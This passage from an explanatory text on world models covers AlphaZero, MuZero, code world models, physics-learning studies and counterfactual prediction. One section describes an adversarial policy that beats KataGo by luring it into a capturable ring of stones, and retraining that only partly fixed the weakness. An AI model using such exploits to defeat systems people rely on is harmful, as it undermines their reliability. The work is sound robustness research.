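To choose a move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of possible continuations. During training, it ran 800 simulations for each move. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree, using the rules to compute each new position. It favours moves that few simulations have tried, that the network gives a high probability, and that have led to high values so far. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network estimates the position's value, or the rules give the exact result if the game is over. The program then updates the average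 value of each move that led there. The shares of simulations that went through each move form a new set of move probabilities, π.

The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules give the result, z. It then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce the following quantity, where c is a small constant:

(z − v)² − Σ<sub>a</sub> π<sub>a</sub> log p<sub>a</sub> + c‖θ‖²

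The first term is small if the network's value was close to the actual result. The second is small if its move probabilities match those from the search, and the third discourages large parameters. The search usually picks better moves than the network would alone, because it looks ahead using exact rules. Training the network to match the search therefore improves the network, which makes the next search stronger.

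In the pile game, an untrained network might give both players even chances from every pile. A search from two counters would still find that taking both wins, because the rules determine the result once the game ends. A slightly deeper search from three counters would find that both moves lose. Once the network had learned that three is a loss for the player to move, the program would need to look only one move ahead from five to find the winning opening move.

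AlphaZero trained for nine hours, playing 44 million games of chess against itself. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million, so AlphaZero's learned estimates made up for a much smaller search.

### MuZero: learning the rules by playing

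*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaced the rules inside the search with a learned model. The program, MuZero, uses three functions. The first converts the board, or recent screen images from a video game, into a set of numbers called a hidden state. The second predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward from a hidden state and a possible move. The third estimates the move probabilities and the value. In training, the program compares its predictions for up to five moves ahead with the rewards, results and search probabilities from actual play. The hidden states do not have to resemble the board, as long as they lead to good predictions.

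| Component | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Position after a move, within the search | Rules | Learned |
| Legal moves within the search | Rules | Learned |
| End of the game within the search | Rules | Learned |
| Legal moves in the actual position | Rules | Supplied by the game |
| Result of a finished game | Rules | Supplied by the game |
| Move probabilities and values | Learned | Learned |

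MuZero can learn the consequences of moves from data because it chooses the moves itself. It sees the whole board and picks a move using its own search and some random variation, so no hidden factor affects both the move and the result. Its training records are therefore records of interventions. Human games would be less suitable for learning which moves win, because skill is a confounder. Strong players favour certain openings and also win more often. MuZero still needs overlap, because it has no data on what follows a move it never makes.

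In Go, MuZero became slightly stronger than AlphaZero. It also matched a search based on the exact rules when both programs had 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. This is good evidence that the learned model is accurate, since longer searches depend on it more. On 57 Atari games, MuZero set a record for average performance, but longer searches helped much less than in Go, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may be less accurate for Atari.

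### Pearl's remark about an untried move

In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, an interview by Mackenzie (2023), Pearl used chess to explain the limits of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. He said that after many games, such programs can learn which of two moves is more likely to lead to checkmate, but "they cannot infer from this anything about a third move they haven't tried". He added that they also cannot predict the result of combining two actions, and that both inferences require a causal model.

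He is right about a program that only tallies wins for each move in each position. After 1,000 games that open with taking one from five, its tally for taking two from five is empty, and it would still be empty after a million more such games.

A network that predicts the win rate from the position and the move will also give a prediction for an untried move. That prediction may be quite good if similar moves have similar effects, but it is an extrapolation that the game data do not determine, like a sales forecast for a price a shop has never charged.

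The remark is wrong about AlphaZero, which can compute the position after any legal move, whether or not it has played that move before. In the pile game, a similar program might have learned, from games that began with four counters, that leaving three wins. It could then work out that taking two from five wins, even if it had never made that move. The search applies the rules repeatedly, so the program can also combine moves into sequences that may never have occurred.

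MuZero can also make predictions for untried moves and new sequences of moves, but these predictions rely on its learned model generalising correctly. Its results in Go suggest that the model often does, because long searches examine many sequences that were not in the training games. These results don't guarantee that any particular prediction is right.

Pearl's broader claim still holds, because AlphaZero depends on the rules of chess, which are a causal model of the board. Chess was a poor example of a setting where a learner has to work without a causal model.

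### Losing strategies against superhuman Go programs

Even with exact rules, a program can misjudge positions that rarely came up in its training. In Go, players place stones on a grid, and a connected group of stones comes off the board when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source Go program, combines the rules with search and a learned network, as AlphaZero does, and plays better than any human. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that beats it. The opponent gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it.

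The attack works even when KataGo's search makes up to 10 million visits (roughly, simulations) per move. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training. A Go expert among the researchers learned to carry out the attack without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports what happened when researchers trained new attackers against the improved versions:

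| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

Between the two tests, KataGo's developer had added positions from the attacker that won 65% of its games to KataGo's training. The next attacker used a larger, oblong ring and still won more than half of its games. The success rates are lower than against KataGo without this training, so the training made the attack harder, but it did not teach KataGo to handle rings of stones in general. The study describes the positions as easy for a human to play correctly.

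KataGo could have computed every capture exactly, so the rules did not cause the failure. Its network probably learned to value positions from games in which strong opponents rarely attacked such rings. This resembles a failure of overlap, though the missing data concerns the value of a position rather than the immediate result of a move. More search may not fix the problem, because the same network determines which moves the search explores. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging many estimates within a search tends to cancel out the network's errors. That works if some estimates are too high and others too low, but it doesn't help if the network overrates nearly every position with the ring still on the board.

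Such a program's record against ordinary opponents is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do against someone looking for its mistakes.

### World models written as programs

A world model predicts how a situation develops under a given action. AlphaZero's developers wrote one by hand when they programmed the rules of chess. Large language models can now write such programs from a description of the rules. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists what a program for a game must provide: the result of an action, the legal actions, whose turn it is, the final rewards, and what each player can see. If the game has hidden information, such as an opponent's cards, the program must also generate possible histories that fit what a player has seen. A search algorithm can use the program immediately if its syntax and rules are both correct.

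Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and records of five games. The model wrote a program, which the researchers tested against every step in the records. They sent any errors back to the model to fix until the program passed all the tests or the budget ran out. In nine of ten games, a search using the program did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. In the five games without hidden information, the search also played about as well as one using the true rules.

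Gemini won the tenth game, a new card game called Hand of War. But the most serious programming failure was in gin rummy, where the program still failed many of its tests after 500 calls to the language model. (The share of training tests passed is 84% in the paper's text and 78% in its table.) Lehrach and colleagues think the complicated scoring procedure caused the failures. Search using this faulty program still beat Gemini, largely because Gemini played gin rummy so badly. Beating a weak opponent therefore doesn't show that a program has the right rules.

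Hidden information also limits testing. Tests can check that a guess about the opponent's cards is compatible with what the player has seen, but they do not check that the program generates compatible hands with the right probabilities, which matter when deciding whether to bet.

### A program that passes every test and still loses

Aguilar Martín examined what a perfect test score means for games without hidden information. He took a small chess-like game and added a rule that the side with more pieces wins if neither side has won after 100 moves, counting each player's moves separately. This rule decided only 76 of 3,000 games (2.5%) between players who moved at random. In the original game, 43% of games between skilled search programs reached the move limit, compared with 3% of random games.

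The tests also came from random games. If a rule affects a fraction r of random games, the chance that it affects none of N independent games is (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>. With r = 0.0253 and N = 40, this is 36%. About 180 games would bring it below 1%, but a rarer rule would need more.

To measure how much missing the rule hurts play, Aguilar Martín wrote a version of the game without it and ran a search that planned with that version while playing the true game. Counting draws as half a win, this search scored 40.4% against a search with the full rules, compared with 49.5% when both sides had the full rules. A program without the rule can still score 100% on the tests and be right about more than 98% of the positions its search visits, but its few errors concern positions that decide games.

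He then asked GPT-5.4-mini to write the program from rules that omitted the tiebreak. Nine of 20 attempts passed the tests, and in all nine cases the tiebreak had not decided any of the sampled games. Those nine scored 34.5% on average. When the written rules included the tiebreak, all 20 programs passed and scored 47.1%.

Given 54 examples of the missing rule from real games, both GPT-5.4-mini and the larger GPT-5.4 still failed to write the rule, although their test scores fell below 100%, which showed that something was wrong. These experiments cover one game and one family of models, and a stronger model might infer the rule. But if no test game involves the rule, the data contain no evidence for it, and even a stronger model can only guess it from general knowledge of games.

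Better-chosen tests can expose the problem. For an invented game with hidden information, Aguilar Martín built a program that passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games but lost every game it played. Replacing one random game with a game played by a competent reference program produced four failures in 8,190 checks, enough to reject the faulty program. He also proved that the loss in average score from a faulty model cannot exceed the probability that the search uses the faulty part during a game. It therefore makes sense to test a program on the situations its search will examine, including continuations that are not chosen.

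Aguilar Martín compared a program for tic-tac-toe with the true rules in all 5,478 reachable positions, covering 16,167 moves, and found no error that could affect a search. This proves the program correct for play, but the method only works when there are few enough positions to check and a correct version of the rules to compare against.

### Verified programs and the real world

Outside games, a correct version of the rules may not exist. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, generate programs for settings such as software projects and hospital triage. Their system accepts a program only if it runs and meets certain conditions, called invariants, in every test case. An invariant might require that the number of waiting patients is never negative. A second language model can also compare the program with the written rules.

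They tested accepted programs on three artificial settings whose true rules they had written themselves. The programs reproduced all 24 test sequences of 20 steps exactly, while a language model that predicted each step separately completed none. Errors accumulate in such predictions, so with an independent 5% chance of error at each step, only about 36% of 20-step sequences would be free of errors. The programs also gave correct answers for values ten times outside the usual range, where a neural network trained on 10,000 steps got every answer wrong. These results are strong, but the settings had simple, fully stated rules, which suit programs particularly well.

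However, passing the checks does not show that a program has the right rules. When Schwoebel and colleagues used a small language model to write the programs, all of them passed the checks, but none handled every case correctly. They say that "verified" means consistent with the invariants and the test cases, not necessarily with the true dynamics of the setting.

Suppose a language model wrote a program for Pearl's drugstore. The checks could establish that stock never falls below zero, that every sale reduces it by one, and that the takings equal price times quantity. The program could pass these checks and still contain a rule that customers buy the same amount of toothpaste at any price. It would then make the same mistake as Charlie, however many steps it ran. The rule about customers is a claim about the world, like the behavioural assumptions in a simulator or the force law in a physical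 equation. To check it, the owner would have to change the price on randomly chosen days and count the tubes sold.

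## Using physical laws: when a model trained on motion predicts new forces

Nobody has an exact rule for how shoppers respond to a price, but physicists have exact rules for many moving objects. Take a lamp that hangs from a ceiling on a rigid rod. If θ is the rod's angle from the vertical and u is the sideways position of the ceiling, the lamp obeys

θ″ + 2ζω θ′ + ω² sin θ = −(u″ / L) cos θ

Each prime mark stands for a rate of change over time, so u″ is the ceiling's acceleration. L is the length of the rod, adjusted for how the lamp's mass is spread out. ω² is the acceleration due to gravity divided by L, and ζ is a small number that represents friction. The left side describes the lamp, and the right side describes what the shaking does to it.

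The same equation applies whether an earthquake, a passing lorry or a researcher with a motor moves the ceiling. To predict the response to a new kind of shaking, we put the new u into the equation, choose a starting angle and speed, and compute the motion step by step. This is the rule for do(u) from structural causal models. It requires no record of similar shaking, but the conditions behind the equation must still hold, which they would not if an earthquake tore the lamp from the ceiling.

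A learned model usually has only recordings of motion, and these may fit more than one law.

### Two laws for one orbit

In *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, Yuan and Liu (2026) consider an object that circles a fixed centre at radius 1 and speed 1. This motion requires an inward acceleration of 1, which could come from a pull that weakens with the square of the distance, like gravity, or from one that grows in proportion to the distance, like a spring's. Both laws produce the same circle with the same timing, so even an endless recording without errors fits both.

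If someone instead releases the object from rest at radius 2, its initial acceleration is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. Yuan and Liu calculated how many times an experimenter would have to repeat various trials to pick the right law with 99% probability, if each reading of the radius has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Trial | Difference between the predicted radii | Repetitions needed |
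|---|---|---|
| Circular orbit at radius 1 | 0 | No number is enough |
| Release at radius 1, reading at time 0.6 | 0.018 | 679 |
| Release at radius 2, reading at time 0.2 | 0.035 | 179 |
| Release at radius 2, reading at time 0.4 | 0.138 | 12 |
| Release at radius 2, reading at time 0.6 | 0.304 | 3 |

Not every new starting point helps distinguish the two laws. If the object is released at a radius of about 1.03, both laws predict the same radius at time 0.6, so that reading alone cannot show which law is correct. An unknown sensor scale is another problem, because a motion twice as large gives the same readings through a sensor half as sensitive. In one of Yuan and Liu's examples, no choice of pushes can determine the scale, but measuring the object at a known position can.

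They also prove a general result for sets of candidate laws that meet some technical conditions. Experimenters can recover the law to any accuracy if and only if every two different laws in the set give different expected readings in at least one available experiment. This applies the earlier idea of identification to a choice of experiments instead of a fixed log.

An experimenter who knows the form of the law in advance needs much less data. With only two candidate laws, three releases are enough. If the experimenter knows only that the law has limited speed and steepness, halving the typical error can require 32 times as much data, even for a system with a single variable. Measuring speed directly, instead of inferring it from noisy positions, reduces this factor to 8.

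### Building the law in or rewarding obedience to it

Developers can build a physical law into a learned model, impose it through the training objective, or leave the model to learn it from the data.

Building a physical law into a model means writing the known equations into the program and training only the unknown parts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) cite a 2023 study in which Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion, which relate force to acceleration, into a network. The network then recovered the law of gravity from orbital data.

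Developers can also leave the network free to predict anything but penalise predictions that break an equation. Tragoudaras, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems*, give the training loss for a falling ball with height y and horizontal position x:

loss = (average squared error in position) + λ × (average of (y″ + g)² + (x′)²)

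The first part of the loss is small if the network fits the observed positions. The second is small if the predicted ball accelerates downwards at g and doesn't drift sideways. λ sets the weight of the second part. Because the second part is a penalty, the network may still break the law a little to fit the data better. If the developers chose the wrong law, the penalty makes the predictions worse.

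Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, applied this idea to OpenSora, a program that generates videos. They first trained it on 50,000 simulated clips of objects that fall, fly through the air after a throw, or slide up or down a ramp. In all of these motions, acceleration is constant, so the velocities v in three consecutive frames satisfy

v<sub>t+1</sub> − 2v<sub>t</sub> + v<sub>t−1</sub> = 0

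Speeds of 0, 1 and 2 pass this check with a result of zero, while speeds of 0, 1 and 3 miss zero by 1. A second network estimated the velocities from the generated video, and further training penalised OpenSora whenever the result deviated from zero.

A motionless object or an empty scene also passes the check. When Le and colleagues used this penalty alone, objects vanished from the videos, so they added a second term that compares the look of the generated video with that of a simulated one. They describe this term as conserving mass, but in practice it keeps the object in the picture. The average error in acceleration was lower without the term, so anyone choosing by that score alone would have picked the version with vanishing objects.

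They then tested the program on conditions outside the training range, including higher drops, steeper ramps, faster uphill slides and altered friction.

| | Velocity error, in range | Acceleration error, in range | Velocity error, out of range | Acceleration error, out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rewards | 0.279 | 3.32 | 0.423 | 6.15 |
| After the rewards | 0.263 | 3.04 | 0.382 | 5.16 |

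Outside the training range, the rewards reduced the velocity error by 9.79% and the acceleration error by 16.09%. These are real improvements under conditions that the training clips did not cover. But the errors remained larger than those of the unrewarded program within the range. (Some of this gap may simply reflect faster motion, which makes the same relative mistake larger.)

The reward probably carries over because constant acceleration holds for steep ramps as well as shallow ones. The reward doesn't specify how large the acceleration should be, so a falling ball that accelerates at half the correct rate would satisfy it. It would also penalise a correct video of a swinging lamp, whose acceleration keeps changing.

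### A transformer that predicts orbits but not forces

Vafa and colleagues studied whether a model would find the law of gravity without any such help. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the planets and their star at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. The model had 109 million parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens, the units into which the researchers divided the data. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

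Researchers developed a test called an inductive bias probe to find out what the transformer had learned besides positions. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate some patterns rather than others from a few examples. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future motion depends on its state, which consists of the relative positions, relative velocities and masses. A model that relies on this state should also use it when learning a new task.

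To run the probe, the researchers invent a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a random weighted sum of its components, and compute it for 100 examples. They then train a copy of the model to predict this quantity and record its predictions for other orbits. They repeat this for 100 invented quantities, then check whether the predictions are similar for orbits in similar states and different for orbits in different states. For comparison, they do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as input.

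The transformer did badly. It often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

The probe also applies to board games. In Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a model that tracks the board should treat those sequences alike. Vafa and colleagues found that models often reconstructed an incorrect board that allowed the same legal moves as the true one. The models had learned as much about the board as they needed to predict the next move.

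Next, they trained the transformer to predict the gravitational force on a planet. The force depends on the planet's mass, but a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the positions do not reveal it. The researchers therefore included two true force values from each test system in the training data. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that matches the predictions, on five samples of solar systems. It found a different wrong formula for each sample. The correct law is that force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them, but one of the formulas, cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), doesn't contain the distance. Symbolic regression on the oracle's predictions found the correct law in every sample.

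Symbolic regression returns a formula even when the predictions are scattered, so the transformer may not have been computing five separate laws. The result is better evidence that its force predictions followed no single law.

The training data covered stars of different masses and orbits of many sizes. It contained ample evidence of how acceleration changes with distance, so the single circular orbit cannot explain the transformer's failure. The transformer could predict positions well without using that evidence, just as Kepler predicted planetary positions from ellipses before Newton explained the ellipses with a force.

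*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) raises a different objection to tests of this kind. According to its subtitle, invasive adaptation corrupts the physics inside a model. If so, training the transformer on a new task could damage the knowledge the researchers are looking for.

### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply to the orbit study, arguing that the transformer failed because of how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals are no more related than any other two, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the published transformer and found that it had learned this only roughly. It represented positions on a circle as four blurred clouds,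 which makes it hard to compute a distance, let alone a force.

They trained new transformers on exact coordinates instead, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the model could see. For short time steps, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

With only two positions as input, the model has every term on the right side of the equation except the acceleration, so it must compute the acceleration to predict well. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to them and extend it. Liu and colleagues tested how accurately a weighted sum of the network's internal values could reproduce the force or the shape of the ellipse.

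| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse | Error in long predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | Lower |

Choosing a model by its accuracy on ordinary orbits would favour the one based on ellipses, because it predicts those orbits better even though it represents the force less precisely.

The difference would matter if a rocket pushed the planet. Two positions later, a model that takes only the last two positions as input would be using only data from after the push. A model that takes the last 100 would still be using 98 from before it, and the ellipse that fits those 98 would no longer match the planet's orbit.

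This is only an expectation, because the training orbits contain no pushes. The study also gave every star the same mass, which made its setting simpler than the original. Finding the force among a network's internal values doesn't prove that the network uses it to make predictions. Still, the results make it hard to conclude from the orbit study that transformers can't learn forces. They also show that the developers had to choose the right input length, and that choice draws on knowledge of Newton's laws.

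### Lamps in an earthquake

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, got a much more favourable result with video. They trained small additions to six existing image-to-video models on 5,206 simulated clips of a hanging lamp in an earthquake. The shaking came from 91 earthquake records and models of 15 buildings. The training rewarded only resemblance to the clips and included no term for a physical law. Before this training, none of the six models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases.

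Each model received the first frame, a video of the moving ceiling with the lamp hidden, and numerical measurements of the shaking. It then generated 12 seconds of video in two-second segments, each continuing from the model's own previous segment. The lamp did not influence the shaking, and the models received the shaking in full, so no hidden factor could confound the relationship between the shaking and the lamp's motion.

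The most direct what-if test changed the shaking halfway through. In 24 new cases, Li and colleagues kept the first six seconds the same, then halved the shaking, replaced it with different shaking or stopped it, which gave 63 altered versions. They counted a model as following a change if its predicted lamp changed course in the right direction, with an error less than half the true change. Wan, the model with the smallest position errors overall, followed 60 of the 63 changes. Four others followed between 53 and 63, and the sixth, SANA, followed 27.

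A model that correctly predicts the effect of a change in the shaking has not necessarily learned every part of the law. Most training swings are small, and for small angles a simpler equation, with θ in place of sin θ, is almost right. Li and colleagues therefore tested three features of the motion, which depend on the first, second and third powers of the swing's angle. The second column below compares each feature's contribution to the squared movement in the training clips with the main swing's.

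| Feature | Size in training | Models that reproduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Resonance: shaking near the lamp's own frequency causes the widest swings | 100% | 6 of 6 |
| Arc: the lamp rises at both ends of a swing | 5.8% | 5 of 6 |
| Softening: wide swings take longer than narrow ones | 0.74% | 5 of 6, given two seconds of motion |

The resonance test compared the lamp's movement with the ceiling's at different shaking frequencies. A lamp moves with the ceiling when the shaking is slow, swings widely when the shaking matches the lamp's natural frequency, and barely moves when the shaking is much faster. All six models reproduced this pattern, with errors of 0.1% to 6% at the natural frequency.

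The arc test relies on the rod being rigid. A point one metre below the pivot must rise by about 2 centimetres when it swings 20 centimetres to the side. The shaking was purely horizontal, so the models could not copy this rise from their input. SANA's lamp strayed too far from the arc on wider swings.

Softening is the hardest feature to learn. The force that pulls the lamp back depends on sin θ, which grows more slowly than θ and is 17% smaller than θ at 60°. A real lamp therefore takes about 7.1% longer per swing when released from 60° than from 10°. Under the simpler equation, it would take the same time at every angle. Li and colleagues showed each model two seconds of a real swing, then had it predict how the swing would continue without shaking. Five models reproduced more than half of the real increase in swing time at both 45° and 60°.

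The models could have copied the timing from those two seconds of motion, so the researchers replaced that part of the clip with a false swing that followed the simpler equation and ended in the same position. The lengthening shrank only slightly, so the models were mostly using the position and speed at the end of the clip. Only 1% of the training windows contained swings beyond 45°, so this is strong evidence that the models learned a rule.

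The models also worked on rods shorter and longer than any in training. Wan's swings matched the true length to within 6.3% in the median case, even though the nearest training lengths were 14% to 17% away. Wan used the length shown in the picture, even when the researchers supplied a wrong number. The exact equation of motion relies on the supplied length, so its average error rose from 11.5 mm with the right length to between 175 and 214 mm with a wrong one, compared with 38 to 39 mm for Wan.

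These results still cover a narrow range of questions. Gravity was the same in every clip, and the models have no input for it, so they can't predict how a lamp would swing on the Moon. Brief events were also difficult. When Li and colleagues trained Wan on clips of a block that rocks and hits the floor, the block in its predictions lost at most 31% of the speed it should have lost on impact.

### A law without a starting state

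Li and colleagues also had models predict the lamp's motion after release from a single still picture. At 60°, two of the models that had passed the softening test, Hunyuan and Helios, left the lamp motionless in mid-air in all 40 attempts. When given two seconds of real motion ending in the same position, both made it swing and reproduced the softening.

This is because the equation of motion gives the lamp's acceleration, so computing its path also requires a starting angle and speed. Two seconds of video show both, but a still picture shows only the angle. From a still picture, the models had to infer that the lamp was starting from rest, in a position where no training clip had started. From 10° and 20°, close to the usual starting position, all six models made the lamp swing in at least 78 of 80 attempts. From the wider angles, only Wan reproduced the softening, and it did so in three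 of four sets of runs.

A model that has learned the right law can still produce a wrong video if it starts from the wrong state. In that case, more examples of lamp swings might not help, because the model needs a better estimate of the lamp's speed. The same problem arises within a long video, where each two-second piece starts from the lamp's position and speed at the end of the previous one. Replacing a model's own previous frames with the true ones removed 61% to 76% of its horizontal error over the next two seconds.

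Tragoudaras and colleagues found a similar pattern with Morpheus, a benchmark of about 130 videos of real objects in simple motions, such as falling balls, pendulums and collisions. Models continue a video from one or more of its frames and are scored on whether the result fits the right equation of motion and keeps quantities such as energy constant. The best score was 0.50 for models given one frame and 0.59 for models given several. The highest score overall, 0.66, went to a version of Wan older than the one in the lamp study, but it received both the first and last frames, so it did not have to predict the outcome. Real videos scored at least 0.90 on both measures.

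Scoring against equations avoids a problem with benchmarks that compare a generated video with a single recording. Two real throws with slightly different speeds barely overlap on the screen, so such a benchmark would mark one of them as wrong. But the Morpheus scores don't show whether a model would respond correctly to a new force. The gravity-like and spring-like pulls in Yuan and Liu's example both conserve energy, so checking for energy conservation can't distinguish them. And because the benchmark has no measure of the picture's scale, a ball that falls too slowly can still score well.

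### Why the orbit and lamp results differ

One possible explanation is the varied external forcing in the lamp clips. An undisturbed planet stays on its ellipse, so a model can predict its path by continuing a curve, but a lamp's next movement in an earthquake depends on shaking that hasn't happened yet. Predicting it requires some rule that connects the shaking to the motion, and 91 earthquakes test that rule in many combinations of angle, speed and force.

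This is a hypothesis that neither study tested, and the two studies differ in several other ways.

| | Orbits (Vafa and colleagues) | Lamps (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside forces in the data | None | Earthquake shaking, supplied to the model |
| Form of the data | Coordinates divided into 7,000 intervals | Video |
| Starting point | Untrained transformer | Six trained video models |
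| Test | Learn a new quantity, such as force | Continue to predict motion |

The reply by Liu and colleagues is evidence that training data doesn't need to include outside forces, at least for a model to represent a force internally. Their orbits had no outside forces either, but the model represented the force once they changed the form and length of the input. But input length alone probably doesn't explain the result for the lamps, because two seconds is roughly one full swing, which is long enough to fit a curve.

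Earlier training on other videos doesn't fully explain this either. Li and colleagues trained two models from scratch on the lamp clips, and both learned the softening when given two seconds of motion. They fitted ordinary cases more closely than Wan did, but failed on unfamiliar starting positions and on scenes with several lamps. This suggests that earlier training mainly helps a model recognise new situations.

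The difference in tests may matter most. Li and colleagues count a law as learned if the predicted motion obeys it in new cases, whatever happens inside the model. Vafa and colleagues require the model to use the same state when it learns a different task. A model could pass the first test and fail the second, so the two results need not conflict. The first test is more relevant to predicting how a lamp will move in the next earthquake, while the second matters more for adapting the model to predict something else, such as the force on the ceiling hook.

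Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training two copies of the orbit transformer, one on undisturbed planets and one on planets that receive random, recorded pushes, with the pushes as an extra input. They would keep everything else the same and run both kinds of test on both copies. If only the copy trained with pushes recovered the law of gravity, that would be good evidence for the forcing hypothesis. If that copy predicted the effect of new pushes but still gave nonsensical forces, the choice of test would explain much of the difference.

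## Answering what would have happened in one recorded event

The models in the lamp study received a complete record of the shaking, but most records of events leave out something that affected the outcome, such as a gust of wind, a patient's metabolism or the wear in a motor. A counterfactual prediction has to keep these unrecorded circumstances as they were and change only the action. Even unlimited experiments may not provide enough information to do that.

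### Two worlds that no experiment can tell apart

An example from *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), a study of hidden disturbances, shows why. Let U, a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, stand for everything hidden about an event. Under action a, the outcome is U. Under action a′, the outcome is U in one possible world and 1 − U in another.

Suppose the actions are two drugs and the outcome is a recovery score. A trial gives each drug to half the patients. In both worlds, the scores for each drug are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the trial has the same results and correctly finds no average difference between the drugs. But a patient who scored 0.9 on drug a would have scored 0.9 on the other drug in the first world and 0.1 in the second. A larger trial could not show which world she is in, because no patient takes both drugs in exactly the same circumstances.

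Randomised experiments show the distribution of outcomes under each action separately, but not how the outcomes under different actions are related in the same case. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) explains that questions about single events depend on this relationship, called the joint distribution. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) prove the same limit in *WhatIf* with a similar pair of models. They point out that experiments therefore determine the average effect of switching actions, but not how often switching does harm.

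For outcomes with only two values, experiments at least narrow the range of possible answers. In the headache example, 65% of people would recover if everyone took aspirin, and 50% if nobody did. These rates imply that between 15% and 50% of people would recover with or without aspirin. Suppose Anna was in a trial with these results, received aspirin and recovered. The chance that she would have recovered without it is between 15/65 and 50/65, or 23% and 77%. The range is this wide because the share of people whose recovery aspirin prevents could be anywhere from 0% to 35%. Recording more about Anna can narrow it. Among people with mild headaches, 90% would recover with aspirin and 80% without it, so if Anna's headache was mild, the same calculation gives a range of 78% to 89%.

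Someone deciding whether to give aspirin to the next patient can often ignore this problem, because outcome rates for similar patients are enough to choose the option that works better on average. Answers about single events matter more afterwards, when people want to assign blame, diagnose a failure or tell a bad decision from bad luck.

### Infer, change, predict

Pearl's method for computing a counterfactual has three steps, usually called abduction, action and prediction:

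1. Infer the hidden circumstances from what happened.
2. Change the action and leave everything else as it was.
3. Predict the outcome again, using the inferred circumstances.

Suppose the distance a boat travels, in kilometres, is twice its engine setting plus the push from a hidden current. On one trip at setting 3, the boat travelled 4 km instead of 6, so the current pushed it back by 2 km. At setting 5 in the same current, it would have travelled 10 − 2 = 8 km. A forecast made before the trip could only have used the average current. If that average is zero, the forecast for setting 5 would have been 10 km.

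This works because we know the equation. In the drug example, we can infer that U was 0.9, but to predict the outcome under the other drug, we also need to know whether that drug gives U or 1 − U. When several hidden circumstances fit what happened, the inference should give each a probability, and the answer is then a probability for each possible outcome. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that without a sound inference of this kind, a supposed counterfactual is "only conditional generation with causal language attached".

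A generative model turns random numbers into an outcome. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that fitting the data does not justify finding the numbers that would have produced the recorded event and reusing them with a new action. Developers could relabel the random numbers separately for each action, for example by replacing each number with one minus itself under a′ only. Each action's distribution of outcomes would stay the same, so the model would fit the data equally well, but its counterfactuals would change.

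*Look Back* (2026) describes models that convert a recorded outcome directly into the outcome under another action. One way to train them is on pairs of outcomes that share the same noise, which a simulator can supply. These pairs contain information about how the noise carries over between actions. The other way is to infer the noise by running an ordinary world model in reverse, which requires an assumption about how the noise carries over.

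The inference is easier when the event is a model's own output, because the software can save and reuse the random numbers that produced it. *Twin Rollouts* (Ma, Shi and Xu, 2026) proposes this for interactive video models but does not yet report experiments. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to text, using a sampler that adds a random number to the score of each possible next token and picks the highest total. Suppose the sampler picked A over B when the odds were 6 to 4, and a change to the earlier text raises them to 7 to 3. With the same random numbers, it will pick A again. A different sampler with the same probabilities might switch to B, so the answer depends on the choice of sampler as well as the language model. In both applications, the result is what the model would have generated, which may differ from what would have happened in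 the scene shown or described.

### The car that disappears from the video

Driving world models generate video of what a car's camera will show if the car follows a given path. Some developers call these videos counterfactuals. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used short driving logs to test whether that description is accurate.

Suppose a log shows a car approaching a junction and then a red car pulling out of a side street. We want to know what the camera would have recorded if the first car had accelerated. The usual method gives the model the new path and the video up to the moment of the change. Nothing in that video shows that the red car is about to pull out, so the model may generate a realistic scene without it. That can be a reasonable forecast, but it is a wrong answer about this event because the red car did pull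 out.

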